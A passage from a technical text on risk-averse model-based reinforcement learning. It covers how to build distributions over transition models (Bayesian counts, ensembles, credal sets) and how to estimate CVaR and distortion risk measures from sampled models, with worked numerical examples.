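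If every step has a new model, however, only the average model matters. An opponent with a transport budget of $\alpha$ can shift that average by at most $\alpha$, so a transport set makes little use of the spread of $\mu$. In the two-state chain, let the distance between two models be the difference in $x$, and let $\alpha=0.1$ limit the average distance moved. The average $x$ then ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, whether $\mu$ is uniform between 0 and 1 or puts all its probability on $x=1/2$. CVaR at $q=1/2$ gives a range from 1/4 to 3/4 in the first case and no protection in the second. A transport set is therefore more useful when the designer doubts the list of models, and a risk measure is more useful when the designer doubts their probabilities.

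## Building the distribution over models

A risk measure can only reweight the models that $\mu$ contains, so the choice of $\mu$ matters at least as much as the choice between risk measures such as CVaR and the Wang transform. Designers usually build $\mu$ from counts of observed transitions, a fitted parametric model, an ensemble of neural networks or a range of simulator settings.

### Counting transitions

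In a small MDP, the designer can count how often each next state followed each state and action. Bayesian statistics turns these counts into a distribution. It starts from a prior, which describes the designer's beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. The convenient prior here is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has a positive parameter $\varphi_{s'}$ for each possible next state, and these parameters work like imaginary earlier observations. After $n_{s'}$ real transitions to each $s'$, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\varphi_{s'}+n_{s'}$, and its mean is

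$$\mathbb{E}[p(s' \mid s,a)] = \frac{\varphi_{s'}+n_{s'}}{\sum_{x}(\varphi_{x}+n_{x})}.$$

Suppose a robot has tried to get through a doorway ten times and succeeded eight times. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the success probability has a posterior mean of $9/12 = 0.75$ and a variance of $9\cdot 3/(12^2\cdot 13) \approx 0.0144$, so its standard deviation is about 0.12. With 80 successes in 100 tries, the mean is 0.794 and the standard deviation is 0.040. With 800 in 1,000, they are 0.799 and 0.013.

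The standard deviation of each transition probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits to its state-action pair. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap between a policy's true value and the value computed by applying CVaR at every step shrinks at the same rate. They assume that observations are independent and that each state-action pair the policy uses receives a number of observations that grows in proportion to the total. The second condition is demanding, since an unvisited pair keeps its prior. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give each pair its own independent Dirichlet prior. The variance of each transition probability, divided by its mean, is then at most one over the number of visits to that pair.

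A uniform prior has more influence when there are more possible next states. If there are 1,000 of them and the first ten transitions all lead to the same one, the posterior mean of that state's probability is only $11/1010$, about 1%. It takes about 1,000 such transitions to raise it to one half.

An informative prior can dominate the posterior too. Suppose an engineer trusts a simulator enough to give its results the weight of 900 successes and 100 failures, and the real robot then succeeds twice in ten tries. The posterior mean is 0.893, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Nearly all of that precision comes from the simulator, which the ten real tries suggest is wrong.

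### A few shared parameters

Counting doesn't work when states are continuous, because the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Wang and Zhou's general version assumes that the true MDP belongs to a family described by a finite list of parameters $\theta$. The designer computes a posterior for $\theta$ and samples from it, and each sample defines a complete transition model. In their inventory example, arithmetic determines the next stock level and only the distribution of demand is unknown, so every observed sale provides information about the same few parameters, whatever the stock level.

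The family has to contain the true model, or one close to it. If real demand depends on the weather and the family leaves weather out, more data will concentrate the posterior on the best-fitting wrong model.

A designer can also avoid the prior by using the bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, used it for two simulated walking robots whose mass, friction and joint damping were unknown. They estimated these three parameters separately from each of 20, 80 or 320 recorded episodes, then resampled the episodes with replacement 12 times and averaged the estimates in each resample to get 12 simulators. In all six comparisons, choosing reward settings by their average result over these simulators worked better than using one fitted simulator, though the difference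 was significant in only three.

Guo and colleagues also show that, for small errors, a policy's average value over the models differs from its value in the average model by approximately half the curvature of its value times the variance of the unknown parameter. In the two-state chain with $\gamma=1/2$ and $x$ uniform, this approximation gives 0.049, close to the true difference of 0.053. Because the approximate difference is proportional to the variance, an ensemble with half the proper standard deviation captures only a quarter of it.

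### Ensembles of neural networks

Nobody can write down an accurate transition model for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so engineers train neural networks to predict the next state. The construction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains $M$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and measures their disagreement as

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert f_m(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2,$$

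where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The networks differ because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, or see different resamples of it. In the common probabilistic version, each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state. The width of that distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

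The ensemble defines a model distribution in which each of the $M$ networks has probability $1/M$. This requires no explicit prior, but the networks are not guaranteed to resemble draws from a posterior. Five networks also give a very coarse approximation of the tail, because CVaR at $q=0.2$ is already the worst case among them.

The optimizer's curse is a particular danger here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained in a learned model tends to exploit model errors that inflate its predicted return.

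### Ranges of simulator settings

A designer with a good simulator can choose ranges for its parameters and sample from them, as in domain randomization. This needs no data from the real system, but the designer must have detailed access to the simulator and know the domain well enough to choose the ranges. Queeney and Benosman avoid both requirements by perturbing observed transitions.

Even a uniform distribution over a range requires choosing which quantity is uniform. Suppose friction lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and stopping distance is proportional to one over friction. If friction is uniform, it falls below 0.32 with probability 20%. If stopping distance is uniform over the corresponding range, the probability is 50%. This choice affects CVaR, which depends on the low-friction part of the distribution.

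The range may also miss the disturbance that occurs. Varying friction does not prepare a policy for a heavier load or a delayed motor unless the effects are similar. Sometimes the cause is a coding error. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found that the code for a widely used block-pushing task set friction on the wrong kind of object. All of the training data therefore had frictionless contact between the pusher and the block, and randomizing the friction setting would not have changed that.

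### What more data should change

The distribution $\mu$ should narrow as data arrive only if the data come from the environment where the policy will run. Guo and colleagues' ensemble represents only the error from limited data, so its spread should vanish as the data set grows. A distribution that describes changes in the environment at deployment should stay wide even as data accumulate.

Suppose a company's robots slip with a different probability at each customer's site, and these probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 across sites. If the company measures $n$ sites precisely, its estimate of the average has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. The slip probability at the next site is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of

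$$0.1\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}},$$

which is 0.112 after four sites and 0.1005 after a hundred.

A Dirichlet posterior that pools 1,000 steps from all these sites has a standard deviation of about 0.013, roughly an eighth of what is needed to predict the next site. It assumes that one fixed model generated all the data, and Derman and colleagues criticize earlier Bayesian work on robust planning for making the same assumption. The company needs a separate distribution for the variation between sites. More data can improve the estimate of that variation but can't remove it.

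### What the product assumption discards

Suppose one friction coefficient gives the robot the same slip probability at all 100 positions on a route, and this probability has a standard deviation of 0.12. The expected number of slips then has a standard deviation of 12. A product distribution treats the errors at different positions as independent, so they mostly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 1.2. A risk measure applied to the whole return would therefore reflect only a tenth of the real spread.

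The product assumption also prevents the designer from pooling data across positions. Suppose the robot has taken ten steps at each position and slipped on two of the ten. If all positions share one slip probability, it is estimated from all 1,000 steps, and the posterior predicts 20.1 slips with a standard deviation of 1.3. With a separate uniform prior at each position, the prediction is 25 slips with a standard deviation of 1.2. Each separate prior adds one imaginary slip and one imaginary clean step, and the product repeats this small bias 100 times.

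Applying CVaR at every step makes the difference larger. At $q=0.1$, using the normal approximation, the separate posteriors add about 0.21 slips at each position, for a total of roughly 46. The shared posterior gives about 22.

Wang and Zhou's every-step equation is in between. Its posterior can pool data through shared parameters, but the equation draws a new $\theta$ at every transition.

Rigter proposes keeping some dependence between states by using options, which are policies that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. Longer options can keep more of the dependence but require more computation.

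### The calibration of learned ensembles

A dynamics model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. If the errors are normally distributed, for example, about 68% should fall within one predicted standard deviation. Theoretical work often assumes some form of calibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the true next state is always within a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation. It notes that recalibrating the one-step predictions of neural networks can help satisfy this assumption.

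*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the predictors was a good indicator of which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small relative to the errors. Only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation after a single step, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

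Each predictor shared 89% of its parameters with the others, which limited how much their predictions could differ. The published method also fed the average prediction back to every predictor after each step, which stopped their differences from accumulating. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions helped considerably, and it is closer to drawing one model for the whole run.

| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps |
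|---|---|---|
| Published, average fed back | 20 | 4.6% |
| Published, each member on its own | 20 | 33% |
| Retrained, five members with shared layers, each on its own | 20 | 42% |
| Retrained, three independent networks, each on its own | 20 | 48% |
| Retrained, five independent networks, each on its own | 4 | 60% |
| Calibrated normal errors | – | 68% |

After one step, the published ensemble's spread was too small by a factor of 6.6. For normal errors, CVaR at $q=0.1$ should add a margin of 1.755 standard deviations, but with this spread it adds only about 0.27 true standard deviations. That is the margin for CVaR at $q\approx 0.85$, so a designer who asks for the worst tenth gets something close to the average. Part of the measured error may be chance variation, which ensemble disagreement isn't supposed to cover, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

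Multiplying the spread by a single constant cannot fix this, because the factor needed rose from 6.6 after one step to 42 over 368 steps. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon, which restored the coverage within one standard deviation for the published model. Within two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was still only 84%, against the 95% expected of normal errors. This shortfall matters for CVaR, which depends on the tail. On episodes left out of the retrained models' training data, the factors worked in only 72 of 180 cases.

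These numbers come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so they don't measure how much the errors would reduce a policy's performance. *HopCast* (2025) notes that miscalibrated models can lead a planner to choose action sequences that are too optimistic or too cautious. Its method, designed for better calibration, outperformed standard probabilistic ensembles on two of four control tasks.

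### Members that agree and are wrong

Rescaling does not help when disagreement between the models falls as their prediction error rises. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on the block-pushing task, using features from a fixed image-recognition network. When they made the floor slippery, the physical prediction error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor, below its 5% false-alarm rate under normal conditions. A change in lighting that did not affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

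The predictors were trained at only one level of friction, so their training did not require them to learn how friction affects the block. Removing the block's motion from their input changed the one-step error by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this, because none of its members would represent the missing information.

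Their predictors were few and had much less training than the original model, but the original model also ignored the block's motion. $\mu$ therefore leaves out the model with the slippery floor, so a risk measure over $\mu$ cannot account for it. The error between each prediction and what actually happened was more useful because it doubled, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted.

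*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. When a simulated run started somewhere unfamiliar, the model tended to drift back towards states that were common in its training data. Disagreement then fell even though the prediction was far from the true environment, and the predicted returns were too high if the familiar states had high rewards. An ensemble that worked directly on joint positions and speeds became unstable instead, and its disagreement was high. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, so the drift probably depends on the architecture.

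### Sets of plausible distributions

A designer who doesn't trust any single distribution can use a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions with no weights attached. One way to build a credal set is to use several priors. In the doorway example, using every prior whose two parameters add up to 2 gives posterior means between $8/12$ and $10/12$ (about 0.67 and 0.83), instead of the single value 0.75.

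*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses relative likelihood instead, which needs no prior. It keeps every model whose likelihood is at least $\alpha$ times that of the best-fitting model. With $\alpha=0.15$, the success probability in the doorway example ranges from about 0.50 to 0.96. For one unknown probability and plenty of data, this cutoff gives roughly a 95% confidence interval.

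The set still depends on $\alpha$ and on the family of models, and it brings back the worst case because it has no weights to average with. But it stays wide when there is little evidence, even if a group of trained networks agree closely.

Löhr and colleagues tested the idea on a small driving task in which a car has to cross an $11\times 13$ grid. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal adds 40. A crash ends the drive and gives a reward of $-8$ instead of the usual $-1$. The expected total reward is 20.4 for the direct route and 14 for the detour.

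The car plans from recorded data, with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. If no crash has been recorded in a hazard cell, the observed crash rate is zero, but the credal set includes crash rates up to 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. Löhr and colleagues generated 150 data sets for each number of observations and drove every planned route 1,000 times.

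An agent that maximized expected reward under the observed crash rates crashed in about 27% of drives. A second agent used the same rates but minimized the CVaR of total loss over the worst tenth of drives, and it still took the direct route when the data contained too few crashes. The third agent applied the same CVaR objective to the worst crash rates in the credal set, and it never crashed. On a larger map, where each hazard cell had a 1.2% chance of a crash, the second agent became reliably safe only after 167 observations per cell, while the third agent was safe from the first observation.

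The experiment clearly shows the danger of treating an observed rate of zero as the truth. It doesn't show that credal sets are better than a posterior, because none of the agents used one. The direct route beats the detour in expected reward if the crash probability per hazard cell is below about 0.166. Treating the ordinary cells as safe, we can calculate when different agents would switch to it if the hazard cells' records contained no crashes:

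| Agent | Crash-free observations per hazard cell before it takes the direct route |
|---|---|
| Expected reward under the observed rates | 1 |
| Mean over a posterior with a uniform prior | 5 |
| Worst expected reward in the credal set, $\alpha=0.15$ | 11 |
| Every-step CVaR over the same posterior, $q=0.1$ | 18 |

A posterior with a risk measure can therefore be more cautious than this credal set. The credal agent in the experiment never switches because its CVaR also covers aleatoric uncertainty. Even when the crash probability in each hazard cell is known to be 10%, the worst tenth of drives on the direct route are all crashes.

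The detour also looks safe only because its ordinary cells have so much data. With 1,000 crash-free observations of each cell, the credal set allows a crash probability of up to 4.6% over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. With only 100 each, the limit would be 38%, higher than the true risk of the direct route. The product assumption again inflates the limit, because it lets every cell be at its worst at the same time. If the 25 cells shared one crash probability, the same 2,500 observations would limit the total to 1.9%.

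## Estimating risk from sampled models

A posterior over friction coefficients contains infinitely many transition models, so a program has to estimate the risk measure from a sample of them. A small sample makes a policy look safer than it is, while chance variation within each model can make it look riskier. The second error is sometimes much larger than the first.

### The sorted-weight estimator

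The program draws $n$ transition models independently from $\mu$, computes the policy's value under each, and sorts the values from worst to best, $Z_{(1)} \le \dots \le Z_{(n)}$. The estimate uses the same rank weights as the delivery example, where the five models were the whole distribution:

$$\hat\rho^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, Z_{(i)}, \qquad w_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right).$$

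Each $Z$ is an expected return over the run in the whole-return objective, and the Bellman target for one state and action in the every-step objective.

Statisticians call a weighted sum of sorted samples an L-statistic. Jones and Zitikis (2003) proposed this one for distortion measures in *Empirical Estimation of Risk Measures and Related Quantities*. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Methods for Risk Measures and Related Quantities*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues, restates the result that, under some regularity conditions, the estimator's error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The estimator is therefore consistent, meaning it converges to the true risk as $n$ grows. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) relies on the same kind of result for language models.

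The conditions limit how steeply $g$ may rise near 0, and a steeper $g$ requires lighter tails. Bounded rewards satisfy the tail requirement, because no discounted return can then exceed the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The estimate can go wrong for the worst-case measure, whose $g$ jumps at 0. A disastrous model with probability 0.001 is missing from about 90% of samples of 100 models, and it has no effect on the estimate until it is sampled.

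For a concave $g$, the estimator is also coherent at every sample size. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) defines coherence for estimators directly and proves that the coherent, law-invariant and comonotonic ones are single L-statistics. It also shows that many popular parametric estimators are not coherent, even when the underlying risk measure is.

Suppose a designer fits a normal distribution to route A's five returns and uses it to compute CVaR at $q=0.4$, which is the mean minus 0.966 standard deviations. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the score is 64.7, close to the correct 65. If the best return rises from 95 to 200, the mean rises to 101, but the standard deviation rises to 51.4, so the score falls to 51.3 even though no return got worse. The sorted-weight estimate stays at 65.

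### CVaR as an optimization problem

The minimization formula for CVaR needs no sorting. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for losses, and for rewards it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^+_q(Z)=\max_z\left\{z-\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-Z,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best threshold $z$ is the $q$-quantile of the returns. For $n$ sampled models, the expectation becomes an average over the models. For route A at $q=0.4$, the expression in braces is 60 at $z=70$, 65 at $z=80$, 65 at $z=85$ and 62.5 at $z=90$. Its maximum is 65, the same as the sorted-weight estimate, and every threshold from 80 to 85 gives this value.

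For a fixed threshold $z$, the expression is an ordinary average over models. An algorithm can therefore improve the policy and $z$ together by gradient steps, using one model at a time. No simple error function is minimized at CVaR, and this method avoids needing one, but it has to learn $z$ as well as the policy.

Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that optimizing the policy and the threshold together gives the policy with the best CVaR. If the loss is convex in the decision, the joint problem is convex, and for their portfolios the sampled version is a linear program. With a neural network policy, the problem is no longer convex, so training may stop at a poor local solution. The every-step objective also has a separate threshold for each state-action pair, so the algorithm would need a second network to represent the thresholds.

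### Why small samples look too safe

If the policy's value has a standard normal distribution across models, the exact score is $-0.75$ under the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$. Under CVaR at $q=0.2$, it is $-\phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.2))/0.2$, or about $-1.40$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The averages below are calculated from the expected values of sorted normal samples.

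| Models sampled | Wang, average estimate | CVaR, average estimate | CVaR, standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.54 | −1.16 | 0.67 |
| 20 | −0.68 | −1.33 | 0.34 |
| 100 | −0.73 | −1.39 | 0.15 |
| Exact | −0.75 | −1.40 | – |

With five models, the Wang estimate delivers only 71% of the intended margin. The CVaR estimate delivers 83%.

The optimization formula explains why sampled estimates of CVaR tend to be too high. The program chooses the threshold that gives the highest score on the sampled models. That threshold usually suits the whole distribution less well, so the sampled maximum is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum. Wang and Zhou prove a related result for non-negative rewards, that the expected value of the worst of $n$ samples is at least the CVaR at $q=1/n$.

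A more general argument covers every coherent distortion measure. Let $u$ be the probability that a model's value falls below some level. Among $n$ sampled models, the number $k$ that fall below the level has a binomial distribution, and the estimator gives them a total weight of $g(k/n)$. The average weight is

$$g_n(u)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right).$$

The average of $k/n$ is $u$, and $g$ is concave, so $g_n(u)\le g(u)$. The estimator therefore gives too little weight, on average, to the worst fraction $u$ of models, for any $u$.

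This $g_n$ is the Bernstein polynomial of $g$, a standard approximation that stays increasing and concave if $g$ is. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (Cao, Hu and Hu, 2026) uses such polynomials to approximate distortion functions. Because $g_n$ is increasing and concave here, the average estimate is the exact score for a milder coherent measure. With five samples, for example, the average estimate of CVaR at $q=0.2$ is the expected worst of five draws.

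In training, the bias matters more than the standard deviation. A value network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so if the program draws fresh models for each update, random errors tend to cancel over many updates but the bias remains. Training with five models in effect uses $g_5$, which has a smaller ambiguity set than $g$.

The loss is greatest for rare models. Under the exact Wang transform, the factor that multiplies a model's probability has no upper limit. Under $g_n$, it is at most $n\,g(1/n)$, which is 2.3 for five samples and 5.7 for a hundred. A road closure with probability 0.01 therefore gets a weight of at most 0.023 in five-sample training, about 40% of the maximum under the exact measure.

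Other risk estimates have similar problems. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) addresses the same underestimation for the entropic measure, and *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) finds it in small samples of heavy-tailed losses. Both use the bootstrap to estimate the bias and correct for it. The correction works less well if the sample contains none of the worst models, because resampling can't add them.

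*Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) uses a batch of episodes to estimate how a policy's score changes with its parameters. This gradient estimate is also biased, because the formula requires the slope of $g$ at each return's true rank, but only the rank within the batch is available. Larger batches reduce the bias.

### How many models the tail needs

For large $n$, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

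$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-q)(t-c)^2}{nq}},$$

where $t$ is the $q$-quantile, $c$ is the CVaR, and $s^2$ is the variance of the values below $t$. Only about $nq$ of the sampled models fall in the tail, which explains the $q$ in the denominator. For standard normal values:

| Tail fraction $q$ | Standard error with 100 models | Models needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.10 | 100 |
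| 0.5 | 0.12 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 610 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 2,100 |

The last row is only a rough guide at 100 models, because on average only one model is in the tail. For the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$, the corresponding standard error is about $1.16/\sqrt n$, so estimating it takes about a third more models than estimating the mean with the same standard error.

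Confidence intervals based on this normal approximation can have inaccurate coverage even with hundreds of samples. Peng and colleagues tested them on four distributions common in insurance, with samples of 300 and 1,000, using a distortion measure called the proportional hazards transform. Intervals based on recomputing the estimate with each observation left out in turn had much more accurate coverage. At $n=5$, a standard error calculated from the sample is very unreliable.

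Finite-sample bounds avoid the normal approximation but tend to be loose. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the largest gap between a sample's distribution function and the true one is at most $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, or 0.136 for 100 models. If values lie between 0 and 1, the error in CVaR is then at most this bound divided by $q$, which is 0.68 at $q=0.2$. For values spread uniformly over that range, the actual error exceeds 0.05 about 5% of the time.

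Tighter bounds exist when the values are bounded. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) cites bounds by Brown and by Wang and Gao in which the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{qn}$ instead of $1/(q\sqrt n)$. Halving $q$ then doubles the number of models needed instead of quadrupling it. The paper's own bound replaces the range of the cost with its CVaR, which helps when costs are far below the maximum even in the bad cases.

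When the values are unbounded, the guarantees depend more on the tail of the distribution. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives exponential bounds for CVaR under the assumption of light tails, though its bounds for value-at-risk need no such assumption. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) extends the results to mixtures of CVaRs and to some heavy-tailed distributions. Bounded rewards make these extensions less necessary in reinforcement learning, but the bound on a return can still be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, returns can be as high as 100, and a guarantee stated as a fraction of that range may be too loose to distinguish two policies whose returns differ by 3.

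### Using fewer samples

For some measures, different weights remove the small-sample bias without extra computation. For the expected worst of two draws, the usual weights for five models are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. Averaging the worse value from each of the ten possible pairs of models instead gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For standard normal values, this changes the average estimate from $-0.45$ to $-0.56$, which is the true value. The weights still never increase from worst to best, so the estimator remains coherent.

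Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed number of samples, together with a fixed set of exact quantiles, can give an unbiased estimate for every distribution only if $g$ is piecewise polynomial. CVaR meets this condition and needs one quantile. The Wang transform is not piecewise polynomial, so it needs either a growing number of samples or a polynomial approximation. Their Bernstein approximation preserves concavity, but their more accurate approximations may not even be increasing, in which case the result may no longer be a distortion risk measure.

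For CVaR, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of the threshold. Each new sample moves the threshold slightly and updates a running average of the values beyond it. The batch can therefore stay the same size, although the estimates are unbiased only in the limit. The algorithm was tested on four problems with a related measure, the average between two quantiles. It took 57 to 68 seconds, while a method that tracked 100 quantiles took 1,206 to 1,272 seconds and was no more accurate. The problems had 10 or 20 decision variables, far fewer than a neural network has parameters.

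Choosing the models more evenly is simpler and can help just as much. Suppose friction is the only unknown and less friction is always worse. The designer can divide the friction distribution into five equally likely bands and draw one value from each. If the policy's values are standard normal, the CVaR estimate at $q=0.2$ is then unbiased, and its standard deviation falls from 0.67 to 0.47. The Wang estimate improves from $-0.54$ to $-0.64$. The gain is smaller with dozens of unknown parameters, because nobody knows in advance which combinations are worst.

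Importance sampling draws the suspected bad models more often and reduces their weights to compensate. For example, a program can include the road closure in a fifth of its samples instead of a hundredth, and give each of those samples a weight of 1/20. When it sorts the samples, the program uses these adjusted probabilities in place of $i/n$. The method depends on guessing correctly which models are bad. If the program draws a bad model too rarely, that model gets a very large weight when it does appear, and the estimate becomes more erratic than under plain sampling.

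### When chance looks like model uncertainty

So far, each $Z$ has been an exact expected value under one model. In a small MDP, the program can compute that expectation from the transition probabilities, as Wang and Zhou do. With continuous states, it usually samples one next state from each model and uses that state's estimated value instead. Queeney and Benosman justify this replacement by noting that each sampled target is an unbiased estimate of the expectation under its model. However, the sorted weights are largest for the lowest targets rather than equal for all of them, and a target can be low because of an unlucky sample as well as a bad model.

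Suppose the expected values have a standard deviation of 1 across models, and sampling the next state adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. The sampled targets then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx 3.16$. With many models, the Wang transform at $\eta=0.75$ subtracts about 2.37 from the mean, instead of the 0.75 that reflects variation between models alone. With five models it subtracts 1.69 on average, because small-sample bias partly offsets this error, so adding more models makes the estimate worse.

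These samples contain no information about the spread of $\mu$, because drawing a model and then one next state from it gives the same distribution of next states as drawing from the average model. Two designers with the same average model would therefore get identical targets on average, even if one were certain of the model and the other very unsure.

The two-state chain illustrates the problem. Suppose its payments are costs, $\gamma=0.9$, the risk measure is CVaR at $q=1/2$, and the program samples many models at every step.

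| How the program finds each model's next-state value | Cost if $x$ is uniform | Cost if $x$ is known to be 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expectation | 3.08 | 1.82 |
| One independent next state per model | 10 | 10 |
| One random number shared by all models | 3.08 | 1.82 |

When next states are sampled independently, half of the samples stay in Start, and these make up the entire worst half. The program therefore plans as if the agent never leaves Start, and computes the largest possible cost. It gets the same answer even when there is no model uncertainty because the transition probability is known exactly.

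### Sharing one transition

The last row of the table uses common random numbers. At each step the program draws one number $U$ between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in Start under every model with $x>U$. Because all the models share this draw, the differences between their targets come from the models themselves.

A similar error arises when learning from recorded data. Queeney and Benosman take one transition observed in the training environment and perturb it in several ways, with each perturbed version representing a different model. This removes much of the error, but the estimate still errs toward caution.

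To see why, let $Z(p,\omega)$ be the cost under model $p$ when the shared chance event is $\omega$. The correct calculation averages over chance first and then applies the risk measure to the models. A network trained on shared transitions learns these steps in the opposite order, since each target applies the risk measure for one $\omega$ and the training averages the targets. For many sampled models,

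$$\rho_p\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega[Z(p,\omega)]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\rho_p(Z(p,\omega))\big]\;\le\;\rho_{p,\omega}\big(Z(p,\omega)\big).$$

Convexity gives the first inequality, because the risk of an average cost is at most the average of the risks. The last expression, which is the result with independent chance events, is at least as large as the middle one because $g$ is concave, so mixing the distributions for different $\omega$ cannot lower the score. For rewards, both inequalities reverse.

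Sharing does no harm if the chance event adds the same amount under every model. Translation invariance moves that amount outside the risk measure, where it averages to zero. For distortion measures, sharing also does no harm if the models keep the same order from worst to best for every $\omega$, by comonotonic additivity. The chain meets this condition, since raising $x$ never makes the agent leave when it would otherwise stay.

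Applying CVaR to sampled rewards instead of each model's expected reward can give the wrong answer. Suppose a gust pushes a robot 10 units forward or 10 units back with equal probability, and the robot's reward is its displacement. Two equally likely models multiply every movement by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Both have an expected reward of zero, so the correct CVaR at $q=1/2$ is zero. A forward gust gives rewards of 8 and 12, and a backward gust gives $-8$ and $-12$. If both models get the same gust, the first model is worse when the gust is forward and the second is worse when it is backward, so the worse reward averages $-2$. If each model gets an independent gust, the worst half of the four possible rewards averages $-10$.

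Sampling the next action adds the same kind of noise. If the policy is random and the program draws a separate action at each model's next state, some of the differences between targets come from those draws. Errors in the value network also count as model uncertainty if they differ between next states. Using the same random numbers to draw the actions helps with the sampling noise but not with the value network's errors.

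### How errors build up

The bound on a value network's errors also applies to sampling bias. If the average target is wrong by at most $b$ at every state and action, each update adds at most $b$ of error and multiplies the existing error by at most $\gamma$. The total error is at most $b+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\dots = b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bias of 0.2 in each target can produce an error of 20 in the value.

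The error reaches this limit if every target has the same bias. Suppose the next-state value always has a standard deviation of 1 across models, and $\gamma=0.99$. The exact Wang margin at $\eta=0.75$ then accumulates to $0.75\times 0.99/0.01$, or about 74. Using five exact values per target would give only 53. Using many models with one next state each, and the same noise as in the earlier example, would give about 235.

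The chain accumulates less error because the agent soon leaves Start. With exact expectations under two sampled models per step, the average of the worse $x$ is 2/3 instead of 3/4, and the estimated cost is 2.50 instead of 3.08. The target for the true value is too low by 0.23 and the final estimate by 0.58, which is 2.5 times as much rather than 10. With ten models, the estimated cost would be 2.89. Wang and Zhou's formula for the effect of limited data contains the same kind of multiplier, the discounted number of visits to each state, so an error matters in proportion to how often the policy goes there.

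Random errors that average to zero can also build up when the agent chooses actions, because it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated (the optimizer's curse). This may offset some of the extra caution from noisy targets, by an amount that depends on the number of actions and the size of the errors.

### Choosing the settings

The number of models should depend on the tail fraction $q$. With $n$ models, lowering $q$ below $1/n$ changes nothing, because the CVaR estimate is already the worst sampled value. In their regret analysis, Wang and Zhou set $n$ to $1/q$, rounded up, partly because more samples would make the agent explore less. That reason does not apply when the aim is an accurate safety margin. For normally distributed values and $q=0.1$, their rule gives ten models and an estimate about 12% too optimistic, while 50 models reduce the error to about 3%.

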